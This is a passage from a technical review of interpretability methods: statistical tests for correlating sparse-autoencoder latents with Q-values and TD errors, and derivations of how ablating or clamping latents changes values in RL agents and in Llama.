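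Recordings from unrelated experiments gave similar results. When paired with the same simulated Q-values, 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats passed the significance test. Collecting more data does not solve the problem, because the threshold for significance falls as the series gets longer, as though every trial were independent. Doubling the number of blocks left false positives as frequent as before.

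Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein propose a permutation test as a remedy. A neuron passes only if it matches the Q-values from its own session better than nearly all the Q-values from other sessions. In simulation, this reduced false positives to chance level while still finding 29% of the real action-value neurons. They then reanalyzed recordings of 214 basal ganglia neurons from an earlier study. The standard regression classified 32% as action-value neurons, and the permutation test classified 3.6%.

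Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, replied by reanalyzing their recordings from rats and monkeys. They first simulated unrelated neurons whose activity drifted about as much as that of the recorded neurons. Ordinary regression gave somewhat more than 10% false positives where 5% was expected. This is a real problem, but the rate is far below 42%. They then applied four corrections to the rat recordings. With three of them, significant action-value signals remained in every area except the dorsolateral striatum. The fourth, session permutation, left fewer such signals, but still more than chance in several areas, including parts of the striatum.

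Shin and colleagues consider session permutation too strict for their data. Their sessions had similar blocks, so Q-values correlated across sessions, and even a real action-value neuron would match the Q-values from the wrong session fairly well. They prefer to randomize the phases of each neuron's firing, which keeps its slow rhythm but destroys its timing relative to the task.

Both sides could be right about their own recordings, since the false-positive rate depends on how strongly the activity drifts. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025) adds an intervention, reporting that stimulating dopamine neurons in mice was enough to create action-value signals in at least some striatal neurons. The researchers still used a Q-learning model to identify the signals, but they controlled the stimulation.

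### Permutation tests for latents

Unlike a recorded neuron, a latent exists in every run, so a researcher can average its correlation with the target over all runs. The researcher can then shuffle which run's targets are paired with which run's activations and see how often the shuffled average is as high. Each shuffle should repeat the whole procedure, including picking the best latent, to account for the size of the search.

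The shuffled pairs keep whatever the runs have in common. TD errors are usually large early in a run and small later, so a latent that just fades over time will match them as well on the shuffled pairs as on the real ones, and will fail the test. The objection from Shin and colleagues applies here too. If an agent plays almost the same game every time, shuffling changes very little, and even a latent that really tracks TD errors will fail.

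Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, compared several remedies on simulated drifting signals and found that shuffling sessions and using pseudosessions worked best. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* explains the pseudosession method. The researcher uses the experiment's own random rule to generate alternative versions of a variable, such as the order of the blocks, then checks whether the recorded activity matches the real version better than the generated ones.

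This only works for variables that the experimenter randomizes, but states in reinforcement learning depend on the agent's earlier actions. *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) describes exact tests for this situation, which randomize the stimuli conditionally. These tests should be easier to run on a simulated agent than on an animal, because the researcher can access the game's random numbers and replay any moment with a different outcome.

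### Value, action, reward and time

A latent can pass all of these tests and still represent something other than value. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner that adjusts its probability of choosing each action directly and never estimates a value. A Q-learning model could still be fitted to its choices. They then simulated neurons that represented only the probability of choice, and 38% passed as action-value neurons. Adding the animal's choice to the regression only reduced this to 36%.

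A neuron that represents the probability of choosing an action can look as if it represents a single Q-value. This probability depends on the difference between the two Q-values, so it correlates with both, in opposite directions, but in noisy data often only one of the correlations is significant. The same could happen with latents in a prompted language model. A reference Q-learner could predict the model's choices well even if the model doesn't estimate values.

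Their solution uses the sum and the difference of the two values, which are uncorrelated if both values vary equally. A neuron that represents one action's value should correlate with both, while a neuron that represents the probability of choice should correlate only with the difference. In an experiment that mixes the reward probabilities at random from trial to trial, this test classified 32% of the simulated action-value neurons and only 5% of the choice neurons as representing action value. It can't rule out every alternative, and some neurons do mix value with action. *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub* (2026) describes a monkey neuron whose activity rose with the value of an object, but only when the monkey was about to choose that object.

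If the researcher has recorded a possible confounder *z*, partial correlation removes its linear influence:

$$\rho_{fy\cdot z} = \frac{\rho_{fy} - \rho_{fz}\,\rho_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{fz}^2)(1-\rho_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose a latent correlates with the TD error at 0.5, and both correlate with the step number at −0.7 because both decrease during the run. The partial correlation is (0.5 − 0.49)/0.51, or about 0.02, so almost none of the correlation remains after controlling for time. However, this formula removes only linear trends, and TD errors rarely shrink linearly. Shuffling runs accounts for a common trend of any shape.

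### A score that penalizes unstable matches

Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, chose latents in a policy that flies groups of quadrotors and that had itself been trained by reinforcement learning. They divided the recorded flights into splits and gave each latent *j* the score

$$S_j = \operatorname{mean}_s |\rho_{j,s}| - \operatorname{std}_s |\rho_{j,s}|$$

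where ρ<sub>j,s</sub> is the latent's correlation with the target on split *s*. A latent that correlates at 0.5 on each of four splits scores 0.5. One that alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 has the same average but scores only 0.1, because its standard deviation is 0.4. The latents with the highest scores became the ones that a second, smaller policy was allowed to edit in flight.

Das and colleagues used measures of behavior as targets, such as velocity and how closely the robots kept to a square formation, rather than Q-values. They had no direct target for avoiding surveillance cameras because the original policy had never encountered one, so they used sideways motion, velocity and clearance instead. The formula would also allow Q-values or TD errors as targets.

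Because the score averages absolute correlations, a latent that correlates at +0.5 on half of the splits and at −0.5 on the other half still scores 0.5, even though its relation to the target reverses. Averaging the signed correlations before taking the absolute value would catch this. The score also doesn't protect against drift that all the flights share, so it complements a permutation test but can't replace one.

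### How far correlation predicts effect

Even a stable, well-tested correlation may poorly predict what happens when a researcher edits the latent. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, measured the gap between correlation and the effect of editing in four language models, on tasks such as recalling capitals and simple arithmetic. None of these tasks involve reinforcement learning, but the argument applies to any network.

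In Guo and colleagues' main example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They ranked the latents with FDFI, an importance score that allows for dependence among latents but uses only recorded activations and outputs. Ablating the top-ranked latent hardly changed the probability, while ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, even though this edit was only a quarter as large. They picked the example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

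Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and the output depends only on the second one. The first neuron then predicts the output perfectly, but changing it has no effect. Recorded data can't show which neuron matters, because the two never differ. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that recorded activations and outputs do not determine the effect of an edit that moves the activations in a direction they never move on their own. In their data, almost all of a typical steering edit lay in such directions, though this is partly because they compared at most eleven prompts at a time.

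The alternative they recommend uses the network's gradient, ∇F, which gives the rate at which the output *F* changes as each activation changes. For ablating a latent with activation *f* and decoder direction **d** at a single position, the predicted effect is

$$\alpha = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[f\;\mathbf{d}^{\top}\nabla F\big]$$

They call this the attribution, and one backward pass per prompt computes it for every latent. The table compares it with a linear probe, which predicts an edit's effect from how the output varied with the latent in the recorded data.

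| Language model | Median size of the attribution, relative to the probe's coefficient | Ablations where the gradient predicted the right sign | Ablations where the probe did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The probe does worse than chance partly because a prediction of zero counts as wrong. It uses only the last word of the prompt, and in GPT-2 and the Gemma models about a third of the selected latents had a noticeable attribution but a predicted effect of practically zero. Almost all of these latents were never active on the last word, so their effect came from earlier words. The same problem applies to Llama in the two-step game, where a latent recorded only at "pick" may have its effect at the word that states the reward.

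The difference in size between the attribution and the probe's coefficients is more worrying. When Guo and colleagues made small steering edits, the attribution predicted the change almost exactly, while the probe's coefficients were typically more than a hundred times too large. In every model and task, sets of up to ten latents selected by attribution also had larger average ablation effects on new prompts than sets selected by correlation. They had larger effects than sets selected by FDFI in three of the four models.

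However, the gradient describes only the effect of small changes. For edits of up to about the latent's highest recorded activation, its prediction was still closer to the true effect than the probe's in almost all cases. At five times that size, the true effect differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half in most cases. Researchers therefore have to run the edit to learn the effect of clamping a latent far above its normal range.

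In a Q-network, *F* can be the Q-value of any action, so the method applies directly. At the last hidden layer, the method is exact and matches DuPlessie's calculation from the weights, but with the opposite sign because the latent is removed. For a prompted language model, the researcher can take the gradient of an action's probability but not of the reference Q-learner's TD error.

A score based on ablation can be unreliable even though it involves an intervention. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited two such scores used to compare autoencoders for language models. When Chanin ablated 500 latents at a time, both scores got worse as an autoencoder trained longer. When Chanin computed one of the scores five times on the same autoencoder, ablating 50 latents and changing only the random seed, the standard deviation was 23% of the mean.

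### Latents that match but never activate

Researchers sometimes match latents by direction instead of by activation. For example, they might pick the latent whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity to a linear probe for value, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this kind of match in a toy network that compresses 32 known features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. In a poorly trained autoencoder, all 22 had a latent with a similarity of at least 0.90, but 17 of these latents were never active when their feature was present. Bal calls them causally inert because ablating them does nothing. In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of the 22 were inert. Of 83 concepts checked in GPT-2, only seven had a match that close, and one of those matches was inert.

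These matches are between directions, so the result is weak evidence about the correlations over time described above. A latent that is always zero when the target is high would not correlate well with it. Researchers who select a latent by its direction should check that it is active on the inputs where it ought to matter.

In the well-trained autoencoder, the inert matches came from pairs of features that the network represents in exactly opposite directions. The usual similarity score ignores the sign, so one latent matches both features even though it is active for only one. Ablating the latent has no effect on the other feature, but steering along its decoder direction with the appropriate sign changes that feature strongly. The same might happen if an agent represented "better than expected" and "worse than expected" as opposite directions. If a single latent matched both but was active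 only for better results, ablating it after a disappointing result would change nothing, while steering with it could still make the result count as better or worse.

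## Editing a latent and following the change to Q-values and TD errors

To edit a latent, a researcher changes the activation vector at one layer and runs the remaining layers on the changed vector. Papers on editing usually write **h** for the activation vector, *z<sub>j</sub>* for the activation of latent *j* and **d**<sub>j</sub> for its decoder direction. The changed vector is **h′**.

### Four edits

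| Edit | New activation of the latent | Change to **h** | Effect where the latent was at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0 | $-z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j$ | none |
| Clamping at *c* | *c* | $(c - z_j)\,\mathbf{d}_j$ | adds $c\,\mathbf{d}_j$ |
| Scaling by *α* | $\alpha z_j$ | $(\alpha - 1)\,z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j$ | none |
| Adding the decoder direction | not fixed | $\beta\,\mathbf{d}_j$ | adds $\beta\,\mathbf{d}_j$ |

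Ablating a latent is the same as clamping it with *c* = 0 or scaling it with *α* = 0. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) derives the scaling formula for an image model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ablates several latents at once by subtracting all their contributions. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) steer language models in *AXBENCH* by adding a multiple of a fixed direction.

The last column matters most for rare latents. DuPlessie's latent 63 is active on 0.56% of Ms. Pacman frames, so ablating it has no effect on more than 99% of frames. Clamping it at a positive value changes its activation on nearly every frame, including many where power-ups and edible ghosts are irrelevant. Ablation therefore tests what the latent normally does, while clamping tests what the network would do if the latent were always on.

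Mean ablation clamps a latent at its average activation, which removes its variation but keeps its average contribution. It suits a latent that is active almost everywhere, because setting such a latent to zero would push activation vectors away from their usual range.

Demircan and colleagues also clamped a TD latent in Llama at −10, following earlier feature steering in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. A latent with a ReLU is never negative, so this edit moves the activation further along −**d**<sub>j</sub> than setting the latent to zero can. If behavior changes, the direction matters to the network, but this is weaker evidence about the latent's ordinary activity than an ablation provides.

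An edit sets the latent's contribution to **h′**, but the encoder may compute a different value for that latent from **h′**. Running the encoder again on **h′** also shows how much the edit changes the other latents. If **e**<sub>k</sub> is the encoder's weight vector for latent *k*, an edit to latent *j* changes the input to latent *k*'s activation function by (c − z<sub>j</sub>) **e**<sub>k</sub>·**d**<sub>j</sub>. With a top-k autoencoder, the researcher should make the edit after the top-k step, because zeroing a latent before that step frees a place for the next-largest latent and so changes two latents instead of one.

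### Keeping the reconstruction error

The simplest way to return an edited latent to the network is to decode all the latents and use the result in place of **h**. Writing **ε** for the reconstruction error, **h** − Dec(**z**), this gives

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathrm{Dec}(\mathbf{z}') = \mathbf{h} - \boldsymbol{\varepsilon} + (c - z_j)\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

The network loses the reconstruction error along with the latent's old contribution. An error-preserving edit avoids this by adding only the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions:

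$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \mathrm{Dec}(\mathbf{z}') - \mathrm{Dec}(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{h} + (c - z_j)\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

The decoder's bias and the other latents cancel. *From Activation to Intervention* uses this form for images, and *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses it for robot policies.

Suppose a Q-network outputs Q-values of 3.0 for Left and 2.6 for Right, and the reconstruction error contributes 0.3 to Left and −0.2 to Right. Replacing **h** with its unedited reconstruction changes the Q-values to 2.7 and 2.8, so Right now has the higher value even though no latent has been edited. If the researcher also ablates a latent that contributed 1.0 to Left and 0.4 to Right, the Q-values become 1.7 and 2.4. Someone who compared only the original and final Q-values would attribute the switch to the latent,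 although removing the reconstruction error had already caused it.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that the reconstruction error accounts for 1% to 15% of the variance in the language-model activations it studied. Even a small error can matter. Jin and colleagues found that some robot policies almost always fail when a reconstruction that explains over 95% of the variance replaces the original activations, as did Grant, Zhao and Wang in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026).

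The error-preserving edit can remove too little of a concept. An L1 penalty makes active latents too weak, and the part of the concept that the latent misses ends up in the reconstruction error, which the edit keeps. If a concept has strength 2.0 in **h** and its latent has an activation of only 1.8, an error-preserving ablation leaves 0.2 of the concept in place. The measured effect is then slightly too small, but this is usually a better mistake than attributing the effect of dropping the whole error to one latent.

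Demircan and colleagues replaced Llama's activations with edited autoencoder reconstructions. They made their control edits the same way, so both conditions left out the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and comparing the two is reasonable. Comparing either condition with the unedited Llama mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of leaving out that part.

### Control edits

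An experiment that uses replacement needs a run with the reconstruction and no edited latent. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes such a run for an image classifier, and also suppresses a randomly chosen latent for comparison. With an error-preserving edit, the run without an edited latent is identical to the original network because scaling by *α* = 1 adds nothing to **h**. It is still worth running once, since any difference in the Q-values means the code has a bug.

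A control latent should resemble the latent under study in everything except the property being tested. A low correlation with the TD error isn't enough, because a rarely active latent will often have one, and ablating such a latent changes little simply because it is rarely active. If the TD latent has an average activation of 3.0 and the control has one of 0.5, ablating the TD latent makes a change six times as large (assuming decoder directions of equal length), so it could easily have a bigger effect even if neither latent had anything to do with TD errors.

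*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports a well-controlled ablation experiment in language models. It ablates sets of latents associated with learning from examples in the prompt, keeps the reconstruction error, and compares the result with ablating 20 random sets, matched for how often and how strongly their latents are active. The targeted ablations lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder type. Using 20 control sets also shows how much the effect varies between sets, which a single control latent can't show.

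For clamping, similar activity does not guarantee edits of similar size. The size of an edit in a given state is

$$\lVert \mathbf{h}' - \mathbf{h} \rVert = |c - z_j|\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_j \rVert$$

so the researcher can choose the control latent's clamping value to give the same average size. It also helps if the control is active in the same parts of the game. An edit to a latent that is active only on the opening screen has much longer to change the course of play than one of the same size that comes just before the last life ends.

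A related measure compares an edit's intended effect with its side effects. In the toy network with known features, Bal defines ablation specificity as the drop in the target feature's output divided by the average change in all the other features. A ratio near 1 means that the ablation changes the target about as much as it changes the other features on average. To test whether a latent in a Q-network is specific to firing, a researcher could compare the change in the Q-value of "fire" with the average change in the other actions' Q-values. If the latent is instead thought to represent how good the state is, the ratio should be near 1.

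### The change in Q-values at the last hidden layer

Each output of a deep Q-network is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations plus a bias:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbf{w}_a \cdot \mathbf{h}(s) + b_a$$

The effect of an error-preserving edit follows by substitution. This is a derivation, and it holds exactly for any network with this output layer:

$$\Delta Q(s,a) = \mathbf{w}_a \cdot (\mathbf{h}' - \mathbf{h}) = \big(c - z_j(s)\big)\;\mathbf{w}_a \cdot \mathbf{d}_j$$

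The factor **w**<sub>a</sub>·**d**<sub>j</sub> is the constant that DuPlessie calculated from the weights, and *c* − *z<sub>j</sub>*(*s*) depends on the state but is the same for every action. The edit has to come after the layer's ReLU, since a ReLU between the edit and the outputs could remove part of the change. Replacement adds a term to the formula, −**w**<sub>a</sub>·**ε**, which varies by state.

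Under the formula, latent 63 in the Ms. Pacman network must change the nine Q-values in the same proportions in both situations where it is active. When the player is heading for the top-right power-up, according to DuPlessie, the latent encourages moving up and to the right. When an edible ghost is nearby, it encourages "right", discourages "left" and weakly discourages "up". These descriptions can both be correct if "up and to the right" means the diagonal joystick position, but the latent can't raise the value of plain "up" in one situation and lower it in the other. The two situations therefore differ in the positions of the ghosts and the player rather than in the latent's effect on the values.

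The edit's effect on the Q-values at this layer follows from the weights, so calculating it does not require a control latent. A control is useful when the agent keeps playing with the edit in place. Any change of action leads to new states, so the researcher needs to know how much a comparable disturbance would lower the score.

### When the preferred action changes

An edit can change every Q-value without changing the agent's actions. If **w**<sub>a</sub>·**d**<sub>j</sub> is the same for all actions, every Q-value shifts by the same amount and the highest-valued action stays the same. An experiment that recorded only the score would find no effect, even though the latent might account for most of the network's estimate of the position's value.

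*Common-Mode Errors Limit Low-Timestep Deep Spiking Q-Networks* (2026) offers a convenient way to separate the two cases. It splits a Q-network's estimation error in each state into the average over all actions, the common-mode error, and each action's deviation from that average. The same split works for the change that an edit causes:

$$\Delta Q(s,a) = \big(c - z_j(s)\big)\,\big[\bar u + (u_a - \bar u)\big], \qquad u_a = \mathbf{w}_a \cdot \mathbf{d}_j$$

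where $\bar u$ is the average of *u<sub>a</sub>* over the actions. The first part moves the level and the second changes the differences between actions.

If a latent has *u* = 0.5 for Left and 0.2 for Right, the common part is the average, 0.35, and the deviations are ±0.15. The spiking-network paper also defines a ratio, the size of the common part divided by the sum of that size and the typical deviation. Here the ratio is 0.35/(0.35 + 0.15) = 0.7, so the latent mostly represents the level of both values.

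Whether the smaller part changes the agent's choice depends on how close the choice was. In general, Left stops being the preferred action when

$$\big(c - z_j(s)\big)\,(u_L - u_R) < -\big[Q(s,L) - Q(s,R)\big]$$

In the state with Q-values of 3.0 and 2.6, the gap is 0.4. Each unit of activation removed narrows the gap by 0.3, so the preference switches once the edit removes more than about 1.33 units. In another state, with Q-values of 5.0 for Left and 4.0 for Right, the edit must remove more than about 3.33 units. If the latent's activation is 2 in the first state and 4 in the second, ablation switches the preference in both. Scaling the activation by 0.25 removes 1.5 and 3 units, so it switches the preference only in the first state.

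A researcher can vary *c* or *α* and record the value at which each choice switches. This gives more information than a single ablation and avoids treating an edit as ineffective just because the agent started with a strong preference.

### Edits in earlier layers

When an edit is made in an earlier layer, later nonlinear functions can cut off part of its effect. If an edit lowers the input to a later ReLU neuron from 1 to −2, the neuron's output falls by only 1, because it can't go below zero. If the edit raises the input from −0.5 to 1.5, the output rises by 1.5 rather than 2.

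The reliable method is to run the network's remaining layers, the forward pass, with and without the edit and subtract the results. Each latent needs its own edited run on each state. The gradient gives a cheaper estimate, which extends the attribution formula for ablation to any clamping value:

$$\Delta Q(s,a) \approx \big(c - z_j(s)\big)\;\mathbf{d}_j \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{h}} Q(s,a)$$

*Sparse Feature Circuits* uses the same kind of first-order estimate, called attribution patching, in language models. The gradient would predict a fall of 3 in the first ReLU case above, where the neuron starts out active, and no change in the second, where it starts out inactive.

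Researchers should multiply activation by gradient in each state before averaging. Guo and colleagues show that the average effect of an ablation contains a covariance term, because a latent may be active exactly where the output is most sensitive to it. In their language models, this term was often larger than the product of the two averages. For example, suppose a latent's activation is 2 in half of the states and zero in the other half, and the gradient along its direction is +0.5 in the first half and −0.5 in the second. The average gradient is zero, so multiplying the averages gives an estimated effect of zero, even though ablation lowers the value by about 1 in half of the states, or about 0.5 on average.

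In a convolutional layer, researchers must also choose which positions to edit. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* compares suppressing a latent only at the position where it is most active with suppressing it at all 49 positions of the feature map. In a game-playing network, editing one position tests a local concept such as "there is a box here". Testing value in the Sokoban agent would probably require editing all positions. When researchers edit all positions, the control edits should have the same total size over the whole grid.

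### From Q-values to the TD error

The change in the TD error also follows by derivation. Take a recorded transition, in which the agent was in state *s*, took action *a*, received reward *r* and reached *s′*. The edit affects none of these, so the reward cancels when the old error is subtracted from the new one:

$$\Delta\delta = \gamma\,\Big[\max_{a'} Q'(s',a') - \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big] - \Delta Q(s,a)$$

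Here *Q′* stands for the Q-values after the edit. The edit may change which action has the highest value in *s′*, so the formula takes the difference between the two maxima instead of following one action. If *s′* ends the game, there is no next value, so Δδ = −ΔQ(*s*,*a*).

Suppose first that an edit raises all Q-values in all states by the same amount *b*. The TD error then changes by

$$\Delta\delta = \gamma b - b = -(1-\gamma)\,b$$

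at an ordinary step and by −*b* at a terminal one. With γ = 0.99 and *b* = 10, the error falls by 0.1 at most steps and by 10 at the last. A latent that moves all the values by 10 points could look almost irrelevant to the TD error if the researcher averaged over a long game.

Real latents vary between states. If an edit shifts all Q-values in *s* by *b*(*s*), the TD error changes by γ*b*(*s′*) − *b*(*s*). Suppose an agent walks down a corridor of three states and gets a reward of 1 for its last step. With γ = 0.9, the correct values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1.0, and every TD error is zero. If a single latent carries all of this value, ablating it sets all three estimates to zero, and the TD errors become 0, 0 and 1. The ablation changes the value estimate in every state but the TD error only at the last step, so it makes sense to report changes in Q-values and TD errors separately, and to list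 terminal steps on their own.

Using recorded transitions isolates the edit's direct effect on the estimates. If the agent keeps playing with the edit in place, it may choose different actions, which can lead to different rewards and states, so the TD errors come from different transitions. Continued play is the right experiment for measuring the edit's effect on the score, but it can't show how much of a change in the TD error came directly from editing the latent.

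These formulas don't cover the Llama experiments, where the TD errors come from the reference Q-learner and an edit can change them only by changing Llama's choices. In the grid task, Llama only predicted the recorded actions of separate Q-learning agents, so an edit couldn't change those agents' TD errors, but it could change how well Llama's later latents matched them.

### A worked example

The two states discussed above can form one transition, in which the agent takes Left in *s*, receives no reward and reaches *s′*. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Each unit of the latent's activation adds 0.5 to the Q-value of Left and 0.2 to that of Right. The activation is 2 in *s*, where the Q-values of Left and Right are 3.0 and 2.6, and 4 in *s′*, where they are 5.0 and 4.0. The target network supplies the values for *s′*. The example assumes that the training program has just copied the online network's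 weights into the target network, so the latent has the same effect in both. The numbers are made up for illustration.

| Edit | Q-values in *s* (Left, Right) | Q-values in *s′* (Left, Right) | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0, 2.6 | 5.0, 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Ablation in both networks | 2.0, 2.2 | 3.0, 3.2 | 0.88 |
| Ablation in the online network only | 2.0, 2.2 | 5.0, 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Ablation in the target network only | 3.0, 2.6 | 3.0, 3.2 | −0.12 |
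| Clamping at 4 in both networks | 4.0, 3.0 | 5.0, 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Adding 2**d**<sub>j</sub> in both networks | 4.0, 3.0 | 6.0, 4.4 | 1.4 |

Without an edit, the TD error is 0.9 × 5.0 − 3.0 = 1.5. Ablating the latent in both networks lowers the estimate for Left in *s* by 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. In *s′*, it lowers the estimate for Left by 2.0 and for Right by only 0.8, so the highest value is now 3.2, for Right. The new error is 0.9 × 3.2 − 2.0 = 0.88. The agent would prefer Right in both states after the edit, but the error still uses the estimate for Left in *s* because Left is the action in the recorded transition.

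An estimate that ignored the switch in *s′* would still use the value of Left, now 3.0, and incorrectly give a TD error of 0.9 × 3.0 − 2.0 = 0.7. An estimate based on the gradient of the TD error has the same problem, because taking the maximum is nonlinear even though the Q-values themselves are linear in the latent.

Editing only the online network raises the TD error to 2.5, because the old estimate falls while the target stays the same. Editing only the target network makes the error slightly negative, so the transition looks slightly worse than expected. The same ablation can therefore raise the TD error, lower it or reverse its sign, depending on which network the researcher edits, so any report of such an experiment has to specify the network.

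The result for the online network also depends on the algorithm. In Double Q-learning, the online network chooses the next action and the target network supplies that action's value. The edited online network would choose Right in *s′*. The unedited target network's value for Right is 4.0, so the TD error would be 0.9 × 4.0 − 2.0 = 1.6.

Clamping the latent at 4 changes nothing in *s′*, where its activation is already 4. In *s*, it raises the Q-value of Left by 1.0, which cuts the TD error to 0.5. Clamping therefore removes the difference in the latent's activation between the two states. Adding 2**d**<sub>j</sub> in both states keeps this difference and raises the Q-value of Left by 1.0 in each, so the TD error falls by only (1 − 0.9) × 1.0 = 0.1.

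### If training continues under the edit

The weights have stayed fixed so far, as they did in DuPlessie's ablations and the Llama experiments. Training with an edit in place is different because the network can adapt to the edit. The results in the next paragraphs are derived rather than measured.

With a squared-error loss and learning rate *η*, one update to the output weights for the chosen action is

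$$\mathbf{w}_a \leftarrow \mathbf{w}_a + \eta\,\delta'\,\mathbf{h}'$$

where δ′ is the TD error under the edit. The edit changes both the error and the activations that it multiplies. To see the effect on one latent, suppose **d**<sub>j</sub> has length 1 and the rest of **h** is at right angles to it. Each update then changes **w**<sub>a</sub>·**d**<sub>j</sub> by *η* times the TD error times the latent's edited activation. In the worked example with *η* = 0.1, the latent's weight for Left rises from 0.5 to 0.8 without an edit (0.1 × 1.5 × 2 = 0.3). If the researcher clamps the latent at 4 in both networks, it rises to 0.7. Under ablation it stays at 0.5, because the activation it would multiply is zero.

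Earlier layers learn from the gradient that passes back through the edit. A clamped latent has the same value whatever the earlier layers do, so it passes no gradient to them. If **g** is the gradient that arrives at **h′**, the gradient that leaves **h** after an error-preserving clamp is

$$\mathbf{g} - (\mathbf{d}_j \cdot \mathbf{g})\,\mathbf{e}_j$$

as long as the latent is active before the clamp. If the encoder and decoder directions are the same and have length 1, this removes the whole component along **d**<sub>j</sub>.

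For this to work, the code has to include the encoder in the gradient calculation. If it treats the added vector as a constant, the earlier layers receive the full gradient **g**, and training keeps updating them to change a latent whose effect the edit will cancel at the next step. Replacing the activation with an edited reconstruction has a wider effect on the gradient, since only active, unclamped latents can then pass it back, and the earlier layers receive no gradient for anything in the reconstruction error.

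Training can compensate for the edit by changing other weights. If the edit lowers all values by a constant, the output biases can restore them. If another latent carries similar information, the output weights can increase its influence. The earlier layers can also move the information to a direction that the frozen autoencoder doesn't detect, and after enough training **d**<sub>j</sub> may no longer represent what it did at the start. A network that recovers its score can perform the task without the latent, but it may still have used the latent before the edit. The effect on the first evaluation, before any update, is a better measure of whether it did.

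Editing only the online network causes a further problem during training. An edit is usually a piece of code that runs alongside the network, so copying the weights into the target network does not copy the edit. Suppose a latent adds *k* to every value, the agent receives the same reward *r* at every step forever, and ablation stops the output weights from changing *k*. Training stops when the edited estimate *y* satisfies

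$$y = r + \gamma\,(y + k), \qquad\text{so}\qquad y = \frac{r + \gamma k}{1-\gamma}$$

The correct value is *r*/(1 − γ), but the estimate ends up 9*k* too high with γ = 0.9 and 99*k* too high with γ = 0.99. This happens because the unedited target network keeps adding *k* to the value of the next state, and each update carries the excess into the new estimate. Applying the same edit to both networks avoids this.

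Das and colleagues froze the quadrotor policy and trained only the second policy, which edits it. The quadrotor policy therefore could not learn to compensate for the edits, and the decoder directions kept their meaning throughout.

### Advantages in actor-critic agents

The derivation is simpler for an actor-critic agent because its TD error contains no maximum. If the critic's output is a weighted sum of the edited layer, with weights **v**, then an edit changes the value by (*c* − *z<sub>j</sub>*(*s*)) **v**·**d**<sub>j</sub>. The TD error changes by

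$$\Delta\delta = \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{d}_j\,\Big[\gamma\,\big(c - z_j(s')\big) - \big(c - z_j(s)\big)\Big]$$

The agent uses this error to estimate the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average action in that state. If the two states have values of 3.0 and 5.0, the latent has a weight of 0.5 and the activations are the same as before, ablating the latent lowers the estimated advantage from 1.5 to 0.7. An update would still make the action more probable, but by less than half as much.

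Many agents estimate the advantage from several TD errors, weighting the error *l* steps ahead by (γλ)<sup>l</sup>, with λ between 0 and 1. This method is called generalized advantage estimation. If an edit raises every state value by *b* and the game is long, the weighted changes add up to

$$-\frac{(1-\gamma)\,b}{1-\gamma\lambda}$$

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, this is about −0.17*b*, compared with −0.01*b* for a single TD error. The effect of the same critic edit on training can therefore depend strongly on λ. If the actor shares the edited layer, the edit also changes the scores that the actor converts into action probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score does not change the probabilities, so, as with Q-values, the edit can change the agent's choice only if it changes the differences between the actions' scores.

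## Editing TD latents in language models that learn from rewards in the prompt

Llama 3 70B has no value output, so Demircan and colleagues judged their edits in three tasks by the model's choices and the activations in its later blocks. When they report that an edit disrupted Q-values or TD errors, they mean that latents in later blocks became less correlated with the values computed by the reference Q-learner.

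### The two-step game

Llama makes two choices in each episode of the first task. It first picks left or right and arrives at an apple or an orange, but earns no points for this step. It then picks left or right again and receives points, and the episode ends. The same choices always lead to the same results, and the prompt contains a record of all earlier episodes in the run.

Llama played 100 runs of 30 episodes each. In the first seven episodes of each run, Demircan and colleagues chose actions at random so that the record would cover more of the options. After that, they sampled each choice from Llama's probabilities for the two actions.

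The unrewarded first step distinguishes a TD error from a plain reward signal. Suppose picking right at the apple earns 8 points, and a Q-learner starts with all its values at zero, a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99. The first time it collects the 8 points, the TD error is 8 and the value of "right at the apple" rises to 0.8. The next time it reaches the apple, the TD error is 0 + 0.99 × 0.8 − 0 = 0.79, although it has received no reward. A myopic learner, which ignores future rewards, has an error of zero at that moment.

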